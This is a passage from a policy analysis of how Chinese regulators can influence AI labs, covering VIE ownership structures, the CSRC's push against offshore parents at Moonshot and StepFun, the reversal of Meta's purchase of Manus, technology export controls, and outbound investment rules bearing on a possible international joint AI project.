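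Companies also bargain before a rule is final. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministries had consulted the main companies about the October draft and taken their views fully into account. The companies may therefore have helped keep API access out of the draft. There is no proof of this, and officials had their own reasons to protect the export of Chinese models.

Smaller companies often do more than officials ask. The founder of an AI start-up that sells to foreign businesses told 财联社 that before the October draft, companies had to guess where the limits were, and many held back their overseas business to be safe (*DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026). Vague guidance can suppress cooperation with foreigners that officials did not mean to stop.

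This suggests that regulators are better at stopping a company from doing something than at making it do something difficult. They can check whether a lab has ordered a certain chip or listed its shares, but it is much harder to check whether its engineers are trying their best to make another chip work.

Beijing could still use the same methods to commit a lab to a joint project. DeepSeek and Moonshot both want to list their shares, and the CSRC could delay either listing until the lab offered to contribute its models and some of its researchers. The offer would look voluntary, as Ma's loss of control did, and shareholders would have no order to challenge. But Ant took 32 months to satisfy its regulators, and a lab under similar pressure could contribute only an older model and researchers it could spare. Officials would need their own experts to notice this, and the people best qualified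 to advise them work at the labs.

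## Variable interest entities and foreign shareholders

Regulators can also use their control over listings to change who legally owns a lab. Foreign funds have usually invested in Chinese AI start-ups through a parent company in the Cayman Islands, where Chinese regulators have little authority. In 2026 the securities regulator, the CSRC, told some companies to dismantle these offshore structures before listing in Hong Kong. A lab without an offshore parent is easier for Beijing to supervise, but its foreign investors have clearer rights if the state tries to take it.

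### How foreigners control a company they cannot own

China limits or forbids foreign ownership in some industries. In most of the country, foreigners may own no more than half of a company that runs a commercial website or app, with exceptions such as online shopping. They may not invest in internet news services or online publishers. A lab that sells a chatbot to the Chinese public generally needs a telecoms licence, which it could lose if it raises most of its money abroad.

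The variable interest entity (VIE) gets round these limits by replacing ownership with contracts. The internet company Sina pioneered it for its listing in 2000, according to The Edge Singapore. Competition Policy International's *A Discussion of VIE-structured Companies from a Merger Review Perspective* explains that, because investors gained control through agreements, they also avoided a rule requiring MOFCOM or CSRC approval when foreigners bought a Chinese company's shares or assets. The name comes from American accounting rules, which let a group include in its accounts a company that it controls without owning.

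A typical group has four levels. The Cayman Islands parent issues shares to the founders and foreign funds. It owns a Hong Kong company, mainly because a tax agreement with the mainland can halve the tax on dividends. The Hong Kong company owns a mainland subsidiary, called a wholly foreign-owned enterprise (WFOE). The fourth level is the VIE, which holds the licences. Its registered shareholders are Chinese citizens, often the founder and a few colleagues, and the WFOE owns no shares in it.

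Five contracts connect the WFOE to the VIE and its registered shareholders. Pillsbury's *VIE Validity Still Unsure* describes four of them at the education company Ambow, and Han Kun's *Legal Analysis on Recent Rulings related to VIE Structure* (2013) describes the fifth, the pledge.

| Contract | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | The WFOE lends the shareholders the money to fund the VIE | Gives the WFOE a right to repayment, not to the shares |
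| Exclusive services | The VIE pays the WFOE fees of up to 100% of its profits | The VIE's managers can stop paying |
| Call option | The WFOE may buy all the shareholders' shares | The WFOE cannot hold them while the ownership limits apply |
| Voting proxy | The WFOE votes in the shareholders' place | A shareholder can break the promise and vote in person |
| Pledge | The WFOE has security over the shares if the others break their promises | Takes effect only on registration, and covers only what they owe |

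The structure depends on the registered shareholders keeping their promises. Morrison & Foerster's *China VIEs* (2013) therefore advises spreading the VIE's shares among trustworthy people who are not heavily involved in running the business. At Moonshot, by contrast, founder and chief executive Yang Zhilin held 78.968% of the onshore company in April 2026, Caixin Global reported, while investors had put in their $2.2 billion offshore.

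### Tolerated without a promise of protection

No Chinese statute expressly bans VIEs or protects them. A 2015 draft of the Foreign Investment Law would have treated control by contract as foreign investment, but the law that passed in 2019 does not mention it. The CSRC's 2023 rules require VIE companies to file with the regulator before listing overseas. According to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), these rules left both VIEs and red-chip structures legal. But a successful filing only allows a company to list, and does not oblige a court to enforce the company's contracts.

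Arbitrators have refused to uphold VIE contracts at least once. In 2010 GigaMedia, a Singaporean company listed on Nasdaq, replaced the chief executive of its Chinese online games business, who had co-founded it. The co-founder tried to regain control by arguing that the VIE contracts were invalid, and a Shanghai arbitration panel agreed. The panel found that the contracts let foreigners take part in a business closed to them, and so concealed "illegal intentions within a lawful form". Han Kun points out that online gaming was unusual, because a circular from the publishing regulator expressly forbade foreign control by contract.

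The Supreme People's Court used the same reasoning in October 2012, though not about a VIE. In 1995 the Hong Kong company Chinachem had lent a mainland firm about $11 million to buy shares in Minsheng Bank and hold them on Chinachem's behalf. The court held that the agreements were void and let the mainland firm keep the shares, by then worth around $700 million. It ordered the firm to return the original investment and pay Chinachem 40% of the shares' value, or roughly $280 million, plus 40% of the dividends.

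In 2016 the same court heard a case involving an actual VIE. A property developer had sold 70% of two schools to Ambow's VIE and wanted to undo the sale, arguing that the buyer was really foreign. The court rejected this argument and treated the VIE as a domestic company because its registered shareholders were Chinese, even though the WFOE had supplied their capital and held their voting rights. Neither side had disputed the VIE contracts, so the court did not rule on their validity, but it urged the education ministry to supervise foreign control of schools more closely. The decision protected the VIE's purchase, but its reasoning would make it harder for foreign investors to argue that they own the VIE.

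A court in Fuzhou enforced Hong Kong arbitration awards in favour of the foreign investor Starr, reasoning that breaking rules on VIEs did not necessarily harm the public interest, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Chinese Court Enforces HKIAC Awards Despite Alleged Violations of PRC Regulations*. Such a ruling would help a fund in a dispute with a founder, but not with the state.

None of these decisions binds another court. The Civil Code, which replaced the Contract Law in 2021, also dropped the phrase about illegal intentions. Courts can still void a contract that breaches a mandatory rule in a statute or State Council regulation, or that offends public order. A Supreme People's Court interpretation in force since 2020 also lets them void investment contracts in industries closed to foreigners, though it is unsettled whether this covers VIE contracts.

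Regulators can make a VIE useless without ruling on its validity. In 2012 MOFCOM allowed Wal-Mart to buy control of the online retailer Yihaodian only if it did not use Yihaodian's VIE to provide telecoms services. The ministry cited competition as the reason for this condition.

### If the state took the onshore company

In a hypothetical case, investors value a lab at 100 billion yuan. Foreign funds own 60% of the Cayman parent, and the founder and some Chinese funds own the rest. The founder is the VIE's only registered shareholder. The state then takes the VIE under a new statute that lets it expropriate shares in AI companies, a power that no current law provides.

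| Asset | Held by | After the state takes the VIE |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms licence, chatbot registration and model weights | VIE | Under state control |
| 200 researchers and 2 billion yuan in cash | VIE | Under state control, though researchers can resign |
| Training code, licensed to the VIE | WFOE | Still the WFOE's, but the VIE has a working copy |
| 100 engineers and 3 billion yuan in cash | WFOE | Still with the WFOE |
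| 10 billion yuan in dollars | Cayman parent | Still with the parent |

The foreign funds would still own 60% of the Cayman parent. Their share of the remaining cash would be 7.8 billion yuan, compared with a stake worth 60 billion before:

60% × (3 billion + 10 billion) = 7.8 billion yuan

The training code would have some value too, but less without the researchers who wrote it and the licence to run the service.

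Foreign shareholders would recover little of their loss through the contracts. The voting proxy and the call option would be worthless once the founder had no shares. The services contract would still bind the VIE, but the state would choose the managers who decided whether to pay.

The pledge is more useful, because Article 390 of the Civil Code gives a creditor first claim on the compensation if the state expropriates the pledged property. But the WFOE could claim only up to the amount of debt the pledge secured. If the founder owed the WFOE 100 million yuan on a loan and the VIE owed it 1 billion yuan in fees, the WFOE could claim at most 1.1 billion yuan.

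The state would owe compensation to the founder, and the amount might be small. The contracts that made the VIE valuable to foreign funds oblige it to pay up to 100% of its profits to someone else, so an appraiser could argue that the founder's shares are worth little.

The funds could try several courts and tribunals:

- **Chinese courts.** The founder, as registered shareholder, has the best standing to challenge the taking. The WFOE might qualify because of its pledge. The funds could argue that the Foreign Investment Law covers indirect investments and entitles them to market value, but the Ambow ruling weakens that argument.
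- **Arbitration in China.** VIE contracts usually provide for this, so the WFOE could bring a claim against the founder or the VIE. However, a founder whose shares the state has taken has not necessarily broken any promise.
- **Courts in Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands or the United States.** The funds could sue the parent or its directors for breaching their duties or misleading investors. Foreign states normally have immunity for acts such as expropriation.

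A treaty claim would also require a tribunal to accept that control by contract counts as an investment.

The VIE would offer little legal protection, and even less if officials persuaded the founder to cooperate. The founder could then ignore the contracts, as happened at GigaMedia, or sell the VIE's shares to a state company. The Cayman parent would have to prove the contracts valid before it could recover anything.

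The structure would obstruct the state mainly by splitting the lab's staff and assets between separate companies. To get the training code and the other 100 engineers, the state would also have to take the WFOE. Foreigners own the WFOE outright, so the Foreign Investment Law would clearly apply and the state would owe market value.

If the state took one VIE without paying its foreign backers, investors in Alibaba, Tencent and the many other Chinese companies that use similar contracts might sell their shares. That would make it more expensive for those companies to raise money for AI. It would also make diplomacy harder if the funds came from countries that Beijing wanted as partners in a joint project, because their governments would be negotiating with a state that had just cost their investors about 52 billion yuan. Beijing could avoid these problems by paying the funds voluntarily. If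 it followed the 40% in the Chinachem case, it would pay 24 billion yuan for the 60 billion yuan stake.

### The CSRC turns against offshore parents

In 2025, the CSRC began telling some companies to restructure, according to a banker cited in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes*. The policy became public on 17 March 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* reported that regulators were discouraging but not banning Hong Kong listings by red-chip companies.

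The CSRC soon confirmed that it had told some companies to unwind, but described this as "normal regulatory requirements" affecting a "small number", according to Macau Daily Times' *Beijing tightens the IPO gate to Hong Kong*. It said that some red-chip companies had opaque ownership and a higher risk of breaking the rules. Withers reports that the instructions came in comments on filings or in "one-to-one guidance".

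Three people told Reuters that the NDRC had prompted the change because it was worried about how companies used the money they raised offshore (Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026)). Lawyers and bankers gave ION Analytics other reasons. They thought Beijing wanted to discourage American funds from investing in strategic industries, limit capital outflows, and keep important assets such as AI models and data under Chinese companies. One lawyer said the Manus sale had shown how hard it was to regulate a company headquartered abroad.

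Withers says that the CSRC cleared only one red-chip company for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a comparable period of 2025. The comparison may exaggerate the fall, because Han Kun counted only 29 such clearances in the whole of 2025. Particle.news' *CSRC Restricts Red‑Chip Hong Kong IPOs* mentions five since December, which is consistent with Withers' figure only if most of them came in December.

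Companies were already moving away from offshore parents. Most now list as H-share companies, which are registered on the mainland and sell shares in Hong Kong. According to Han Kun, red-chip and other indirect listings fell from 45% of Hong Kong clearances in 2024 to 22% in 2025. By 18 March 2026, only about 27 of that year's 186 Hong Kong applicants planned a red-chip listing, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2026, there were 186 companies listed*. VIEs were rarer still, accounting for 28 of the 470 filings since the 2023 rules began.

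Even a small company risks a fine if it lists abroad without completing the CSRC's filing. In April the CSRC proposed its first such fines, totalling 5.2 million yuan, against a food company from Heilongjiang, its executives and its advisers, according to China Daily's *China to issue first fine for overseas listing rule breach* (2026). Nasdaq had suspended the company's shares within hours of their debut.

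The CSRC has also made moving onshore more attractive. Caixin's *China Backs Hong Kong Firms for Mainland Listings* (2026) reported that the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, promised in August to support Hong Kong-listed companies that also want to sell shares on the mainland.

### StepFun moves and Moonshot asks for an exemption

StepFun had good reasons to comply quickly. Its investors include funds belonging to Shanghai's city and district governments, and state investors need extra approvals to hold shares abroad. Caixin Global adds that regulators were likely to ask why a company with so much Chinese capital needed an offshore parent. On 3 April StepFun converted its main Shanghai company into a joint-stock company, the form it needed to issue H shares.

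Moonshot was harder to move because its investors had invested offshore. In April it was still undecided. TNW's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* reported that it then asked to keep its VIE but concluded that an exemption was unlikely. Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reported that it emailed shareholders in the week of 19 May to say it would begin dismantling the structure.

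In July, Moonshot AI asked shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). It reportedly filed confidentially at the start of September (TechNode, *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing*, 2026). A week later it was also considering Shanghai, partly because Hong Kong had a long queue of applicants, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026).

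A Wall Street Journal report relayed by 钛媒体 in mid-November described the closure of Moonshot's Cayman parent as still a plan. Moonshot would buy back early investors' offshore shares so that they could reinvest onshore. Some September reports had implied that the restructuring was already over. Osawa, for example, wrote in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that Moonshot "went through an overhaul" to remove its overseas parent. Moonshot was considering a listing in the first quarter of 2027 that could raise up to $5 billion.

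All the investors must accept the buy-back price. Moonshot's valuation rose from $20 billion in May to $50 billion by the autumn, so the price of a 1% stake rose from $200 million to $500 million during the legal work. The parent is unlikely to have enough cash to buy out everyone at once. It might have to buy them out in stages, with early sellers reinvesting their proceeds before it paid the next group.

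Tax could leave investors with smaller stakes. For example, a fund might have paid $10 million for shares now worth $500 million. If China's tax authorities treated the buy-back as an indirect sale of a Chinese business, they could take 10% of the gain, or $49 million. The fund would have $451 million left to reinvest, enough for about 0.9% of the company instead of 1%. Tax relief for restructurings within a group might reduce the bill, and so might a lower buy-back price, if the authorities accepted it.

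Unhappy shareholders can cause further delay. Recurrent.ai, an AI software company that owns shares in Moonshot, and some of Recurrent.ai's investors have accused Yang and Moonshot's chief technology officer, Zhang Yutao, of wrongdoing. In October the two executives were in talks to settle the dispute before the listing, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026).

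Caixin Global estimates that a full unwinding takes six to twelve months, plus regulatory reviews. Moonshot's was still unfinished after six months. There seems to be no published figure for the cost, but bankers told Reuters that it might make some companies abandon their listings. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons advised AI companies in April not to rush. Withers says that some investment contracts from 2025 already provided for both a red-chip and an H-share listing.

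Foreign funds also lose flexibility. As direct shareholders in a mainland company, they must follow exchange controls when they take money out, and they cannot sell for 12 months after the listing. The Journal's report suggests that Moonshot's investors may still be able to deal in dollars through entities outside the mainland, which would reduce the effect.

### What the largest groups keep offshore

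The CSRC's instructions apply to companies that want to list, so they have not forced Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu, which listed years ago, to move. The CSRC could make the same demand of ByteDance if it tried to list.

| Group | Main things still offshore |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cayman parent with shares in New York and Hong Kong; foreign shopping sites such as Lazada; cloud data centres abroad |
| Tencent | Cayman parent with shares in Hong Kong; foreign games companies such as Riot Games |
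| Baidu | Cayman parent with shares in New York and Hong Kong; few large foreign businesses |
| ByteDance | Unlisted Cayman parent; TikTok's business outside the United States, and a minority stake in the American one |

These firms' AI teams are mostly in China, so the state can reach the researchers through the mainland companies that employ them. Computing power rented abroad is harder to reach. If an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore signed the contract for a data centre in Malaysia, the state would not gain that contract by taking over Alibaba's Chinese companies. Officials would have to get the Cayman parent's board to order the subsidiary to share the computing power, and foreign shareholders could sue the board for giving that order.

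### Whether moving onshore makes a takeover easier

Frank Bi, a partner at the law firm Ashurst, told ION Analytics that regulators can supervise an H-share company directly because the listed company is itself Chinese. They can order it to change its charter or answer questions about its owners. State funds can also invest without sending money abroad, and a Chinese court reorganising the company would have authority over the group's parent company. The lab would also find it harder to leave China, because it would have no foreign parent to which it could gradually move staff and technology.

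An outright taking would not become much easier. The state would still need a new statute to expropriate shares, and foreign investors who held those shares directly would have a straightforward claim to market value under the Foreign Investment Law, without having to prove that a set of contracts was valid. They would also gain ordinary shareholders' rights against the managers. In January 2025 the Supreme People's Court published model cases that upheld foreign investors' rights in disputes over directors' misconduct and access to company information, according to Mondaq's *Supreme People's Court Releases Landmark Cases on Foreign Investment Protection*.

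Moving onshore could even make a quiet takeover harder. When Yang was the registered owner of almost 79% of Moonshot's onshore company, he could have signed over control of it by himself, though the offshore investors could have sued. Once those investors become shareholders in the onshore company, his stake will shrink, and he may no longer have a two-thirds majority. Yang could keep control by putting the investors into partnerships that he manages, as Liang Wenfeng did at DeepSeek, but investors who have already negotiated rights offshore would probably resist.

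A listing would also give the lab's shares a public market price, making it hard for the state to offer shareholders much less and describe the offer as market value.

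## Security review of foreign purchases and control of technology exports

A foreign fund that owns part of a lab usually leaves the researchers where they are, but a foreign company that buys the whole lab may move its staff and technology abroad. The Chinese government can prohibit such a purchase and can separately refuse to let technology leave the country. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it.

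### How the security review works

Article 59 of the National Security Law provides for reviews of foreign investment that may affect national security, and Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law repeats the requirement. The planning commission (NDRC) and the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) set out the procedure in the *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), which took effect in January 2021. The two agencies head a review office inside the NDRC.

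Investors in military industries, or in sites near military facilities, must file with this office before investing any amount. Investors in other important fields must file if the investment bears on national security and gives them actual control of the company. These fields include energy, finance, internet services and "key technologies". The measures do not mention AI, but *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the American law firm O'Melveny, says that people have come to accept that the wording covers it.

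A foreign investor has actual control if it owns at least half the company. The translation in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator* puts the threshold at "more than 50%", while another has "not less than 50%". The second is probably right, because the Chinese phrase normally includes the number itself, so a foreign partner in an equally split joint venture would have control. An investor with a smaller stake also has control if its votes can strongly influence the board or the shareholders' meeting, or if it has a major influence over business decisions, staff, finances or technology. A foreign partner with 5% of a lab and a contractual right to decide which models the lab trains could easily meet this test.

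The office has 15 working days to decide whether a filed investment needs a review. A general review takes up to 30 working days, and if that raises concerns, a special review takes up to 60 more. Together these stages can take 105 working days, or about five months, but the office may extend the special review, and the measures set no limit on the extension. Time that the parties spend supplying extra documents does not count, and the review period starts again if they change their plan. The parties may not go ahead with the investment during the process.

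The office can approve the investment, approve it on conditions that the parties accept in writing, or prohibit it. If the parties have already closed a prohibited deal, Article 12 requires them to dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so the parties cannot ask for administrative reconsideration or sue. They have even less recourse than an owner whose property the state expropriates.

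The measures set no fine for failing to file. The office first orders the investor to file, and can order a sale if the investor refuses. It also enters the failure in the national credit information system, which can lead other agencies to impose their own penalties. An investor who expects the deal to be rejected might therefore be tempted to close it before filing and hope nobody objects.

### Manus leaves China and returns to independence

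Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus, started a software company in Wuhan around 2015. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces what followed. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was founded in April 2022, and its engineers reportedly built the early version of Manus. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., was set up around 2023. Manus opened to invited users in March 2025 as a general-purpose agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little human help. Within weeks the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, and one of its partners joined the board.

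American investors had reasons to want such a company out of China. Since January 2025, US rules have prohibited some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. According to *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, funds commonly respond by requiring start-ups with Chinese origins to close their Chinese companies, relocate key staff and stop serving Chinese customers.

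Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Morgan Lewis says that the original Chinese company was dissolved, but Peng's *The Compliance Of The Meta-Manus Transaction* (2026) says that the Chinese companies kept their less important business. Peng also says that a different Beijing company, Red Butterfly, launched the product. By December, Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

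On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The deal closed that month, according to O'Melveny.

MOFCOM said on 8 January 2026 that it would work with other departments to assess whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China.

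On 27 April, the review office published a one-sentence decision that gave no reasons. The official English version, in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), prohibits foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and orders the parties to revoke the deal. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called the move unexpected. According to O'Melveny, China had never before used these measures to order the reversal of a closed deal.

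Meta had already absorbed Manus's operations, so the separation took months. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August, Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some data from its time under Meta, which users could back up and restore. No order can undo what Meta's engineers learned from Manus in the five months before they lost access, and nobody outside Meta can easily check what that was.

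On 8 October Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The company had reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a Hong Kong listing, but it will not start the listing process before 2027.

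The reported valuation was $4 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, about twice what Meta had paid. But annualised revenue had reportedly grown fivefold by June, to about $500 million. Meta had therefore paid about 20 times revenue and the new investors about 8 times:

$2 billion ÷ $100 million = 20

$4 billion ÷ $500 million = 8

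Losing the chance to sell to an American company may explain part of the fall. Investors also tend to pay a lower multiple as a company grows, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to Beijing.

### Whether China had jurisdiction over a Singapore company

The buyer was American and the company it bought was in Singapore, yet the measures cover only investment "directly or indirectly" made in China. The review office did not explain how the deal met that condition. Trivium China's *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026), published the next day, said the basis for jurisdiction was unknown.

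Chinese lawyers have tried to supply one. Peng argues that the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta formed a single arrangement that transferred a Chinese business to a foreign buyer. On this view, the regulator may look at the substance of the arrangement even if each step was lawful and the first steps took place between companies under the same founders. The Chambers article relies on the words "or indirectly" and on the office's use of the word "project". The office used that word instead of saying that Meta had bought shares in a particular company, which suggests that it was treating the technology, team and product as one business with Chinese roots.

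The weakness in both arguments is that the measures list the purchase of shares or assets in a "domestic enterprise", and by December 2025 most of what Meta wanted had left the domestic enterprises. To count the earlier move as part of Meta's investment, officials would need to link the two, for example with evidence that the founders had moved in order to sell. They published no such evidence. The Chambers article says that its account is a reconstruction and that the decision does not identify the legal link between Manus's Chinese origins and the review.

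The decision is final, so no court will settle the question. Trivium China expected Beijing to broaden the review so that it clearly covered cases like Manus. A government action plan in July called for revised rules on foreign acquisitions of Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China unveils action plan to stabilize, optimize foreign investment* (2026). Those rules would be an obvious place to broaden the review.

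Officials had other laws available, but O'Melveny points out that rules on technology exports and data transfers do not let regulators reverse a change of ownership. Competition law does, but unlike the security review, it would have required the competition authority to have evidence of harm to competition and to publish its reasons.

### Why Meta obeyed

Chinese officials could not seize Manus's shares or servers in Singapore, and Trivium China was unsure what the officials could do if the parties ignored the order. Morgan Lewis argues that enforcement depends on how much the parties still have to lose in China. A buyer may have customers or suppliers there, and founders may have relatives.

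Defying the order would have put much more at risk for Meta than the $2 billion purchase. Its apps are blocked in mainland China, but its annual report for 2024 showed about $18 billion of revenue from customers there, mostly companies advertising to people abroad. Two of Manus's executives were also in China. A buyer with no Chinese business, dealing with founders who had all emigrated, might well have ignored the order.

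Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, insisted that the order did not stop AI companies from going abroad. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, however, Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, thinks officials saw Manus's move to Singapore as an attempt to evade regulation, and that the sale to a large American company strengthened their objections.

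The order may also weaken the argument that a start-up that has left China is no longer subject to American limits on investing in Chinese AI. Morgan Lewis warns that US regulators may now treat Beijing's claim over Manus as evidence that such companies are still Chinese.

### What the export catalogue covers

China controls technology exports through a catalogue that lists prohibited technologies and restricted technologies, which need a licence. "Export" includes licensing a trade secret, investing technology in a foreign company and giving technical help. To export a restricted technology, a company first applies for permission to negotiate, and officials have 30 working days to decide. It may hold substantive talks and sign a contract only after getting this permission, and the contract takes effect when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) grants the export licence. A lab would therefore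 break the rules if it began detailed negotiations with a joint project over restricted technology before getting permission to negotiate.

Lawyers disagree about whether the catalogue covered Manus. Morgan Lewis reads the version then in force as having no entry for AI agents, large language models or generative AI. Commentators most often cite entry 086501X, on information processing. It includes algorithms that recommend content to individual users, but Morgan Lewis says these do not neatly match software that plans tasks and uses tools. The Chambers article adds that the entry covers speech recognition and AI interfaces only if they are specially designed for Chinese or China's minority languages.

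Zhou's reading is more favourable to the regulators. He says that Manus's algorithms, system architecture and methods of coordinating several models raised serious concerns under the export rules. He adds that their transfer needed approval "to the extent" they fell within a controlled category, but he does not identify an entry that covers them.

The draft catalogue of October 2026 supports Morgan Lewis's reading of the old text. Its new AI entries include large models, agents and computing clusters, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). Regulators would have had less reason to add agents if the existing entries had clearly covered them, though ministries sometimes add an entry to remove doubt. A researcher quoted by Global Times says the draft prohibits the export of "core" large models and restricts "important" ones.

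The draft also proposes automatic licences for some AI exports, including those for joint research and development overseas, which could matter a great deal to a joint project. A lab would presumably still have to apply, and the provision would not help with prohibited technology. But it suggests that MOFCOM does not regard research with foreigners as a problem in itself.

The Foreign Trade Law has long let MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, temporarily restrict exports of technologies outside the catalogue. A revision in force since 1 March 2026 adds national sovereignty, security and development interests to the law's general provisions, according to Caixin's *China Revises Foreign Trade Law to Include National Security* (2025), and lets authorities restrict trade linked to activities that endanger them. Authorities could therefore order a lab to stop exporting a technology that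 the catalogue does not restrict.

### TikTok's algorithm

In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, MOFCOM and the science ministry added recommendation algorithms to the restricted list, as "personalised information push services based on data analysis". They named no company, but ByteDance said it would comply. Any sale that included the algorithm now needed a Chinese licence.

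The sale stalled, partly because American courts blocked Trump's other orders against the app and a new president took office. When the Biden administration revived the demand in 2023, MOFCOM said a sale would involve exporting technology and need its approval. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell the app or leave the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

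The two governments settled the matter in talks that September. Chinese officials said the agreement included licensing the algorithm and that Beijing would review the export under Chinese law. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the protection of American users' data and the recommendation system. American investors hold a majority stake, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data, and ByteDance still owns the original.

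The catalogue entry gave Beijing a say over TikTok's algorithm, its most valuable part, and probably helped turn a sale of the algorithm into a licence, though it did not prevent a deal. The deal is the closest precedent for a Chinese company contributing export-controlled AI technology to a venture under foreign control. It took more than five years, and ByteDance agreed only because it would otherwise have lost one of its largest markets. A joint project could offer a lab the same kind of licence, but it could not threaten the lab with a comparable loss.

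### Investment in both directions

When Manus moved to Singapore, China's rules on outbound investment mainly covered money and approvals. State Council Order No. 837, in force since 1 July 2026, directly regulates the movement of technology and people. Article 13 forbids investors to transfer prohibited technology, or restricted technology without permission, by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training. A lab therefore cannot avoid the export catalogue by sending engineers who know the technology to Singapore.

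Article 15 provides for a security review of outbound investments and of the "transfer or disposal" of related assets and rights. The order covers companies, other organisations and individual residents of China, and it defines investment broadly enough to include contributing assets in return for management rights abroad. A lab that gave its model weights to a foreign research centre in exchange for a board seat might well be making an outbound investment.

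Unlike the rules on inbound review, Order No. 837 provides for fines. An investor that makes a prohibited investment and then ignores an order to end it owes between 0.5% and 1% of the amount invested. Officials can also confiscate illegal gains, order the investor to sell and ban it from investing abroad for up to three years, which would hurt a large company much more than the fine.

*Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, from Tracking People's Daily, says the order gives the state "tremendous power" over all types of outbound investment. This describes the text fairly, though Article 13 still depends on what the export catalogue lists. If the order had applied in 2025, officials could have reviewed Manus's move before Meta became involved, and would not have needed to treat a purchase in Singapore as an investment in China.

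In October 2026 the NDRC issued measures to replace its 2017 rules on outbound investment. The measures were due to take effect on 1 December and were meant to improve the reporting of large overseas reinvestments, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026). Chu's *China's NDRC issues updated outbound investment rules* (2026) reports that projects need the NDRC's prior approval if they are in sensitive countries, such as those in conflict, or in sensitive sectors, such as weapons development. A civilian AI centre in Switzerland would not obviously need that approval, but a project that tested models for military risks might.

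Order No. 837 also allows officials to restrict trade and investment by foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese ones or discriminate against Chinese investors. The State Council's 2026 provisions on supply-chain security contain similar countermeasures. These countermeasures are mainly threats against foreigners, so they would matter to a joint project mostly if a foreign partner withdrew and stopped supplying chips or software to Chinese members.

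The government has relied on informal guidance for incoming investment. The April 2026 instruction to refuse American capital unless officials approve it goes further than the security review, because it covers small stakes that give the investor no control. Reuters corrected its account of the ByteDance case to say that regulators had "decided on" similar limits, not that they had told the company. A lab cannot know how long approval will take or on what grounds officials might refuse. A Chinese lab in a joint project partly funded by the United States would be wise to ask whether its share of the budget counts as American capital.

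### The permissions a joint project would need

All these powers let officials block transactions. When the review office reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, the state did not take ownership of the company. The investors in the October round were private firms, and the order did not require Manus to work for the government, share its code or return to Beijing. If China wanted to contribute a lab to a joint project abroad, the same officials would have to give permission, but someone else would have to persuade the lab to take part.

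| What the lab would do | Permission it might need | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Give foreign partners a large stake or influence over its research | Clearance under the foreign investment security review | The review office, headed by the NDRC and MOFCOM |
| Send restricted technology abroad, or engineers to pass it on | An export licence, which might be automatic for some joint research | MOFCOM, with the science ministry |
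| Put weights, equipment or money into a foreign centre in return for rights | Outbound investment filing or approval, and possibly a security review | The NDRC and MOFCOM |
| Accept American funding | Approval under informal guidance | The NDRC and other agencies |

Two agencies grant most of these permissions, so the lab could probably get them quickly if the leadership wanted a joint project. The powers might also help officials persuade an unwilling founder, because a founder who cannot sell to Meta or raise money in California has fewer alternatives to Beijing's proposals. However, Manus found new investors easily and DeepSeek turned investors away, so a successful lab would not be desperate.

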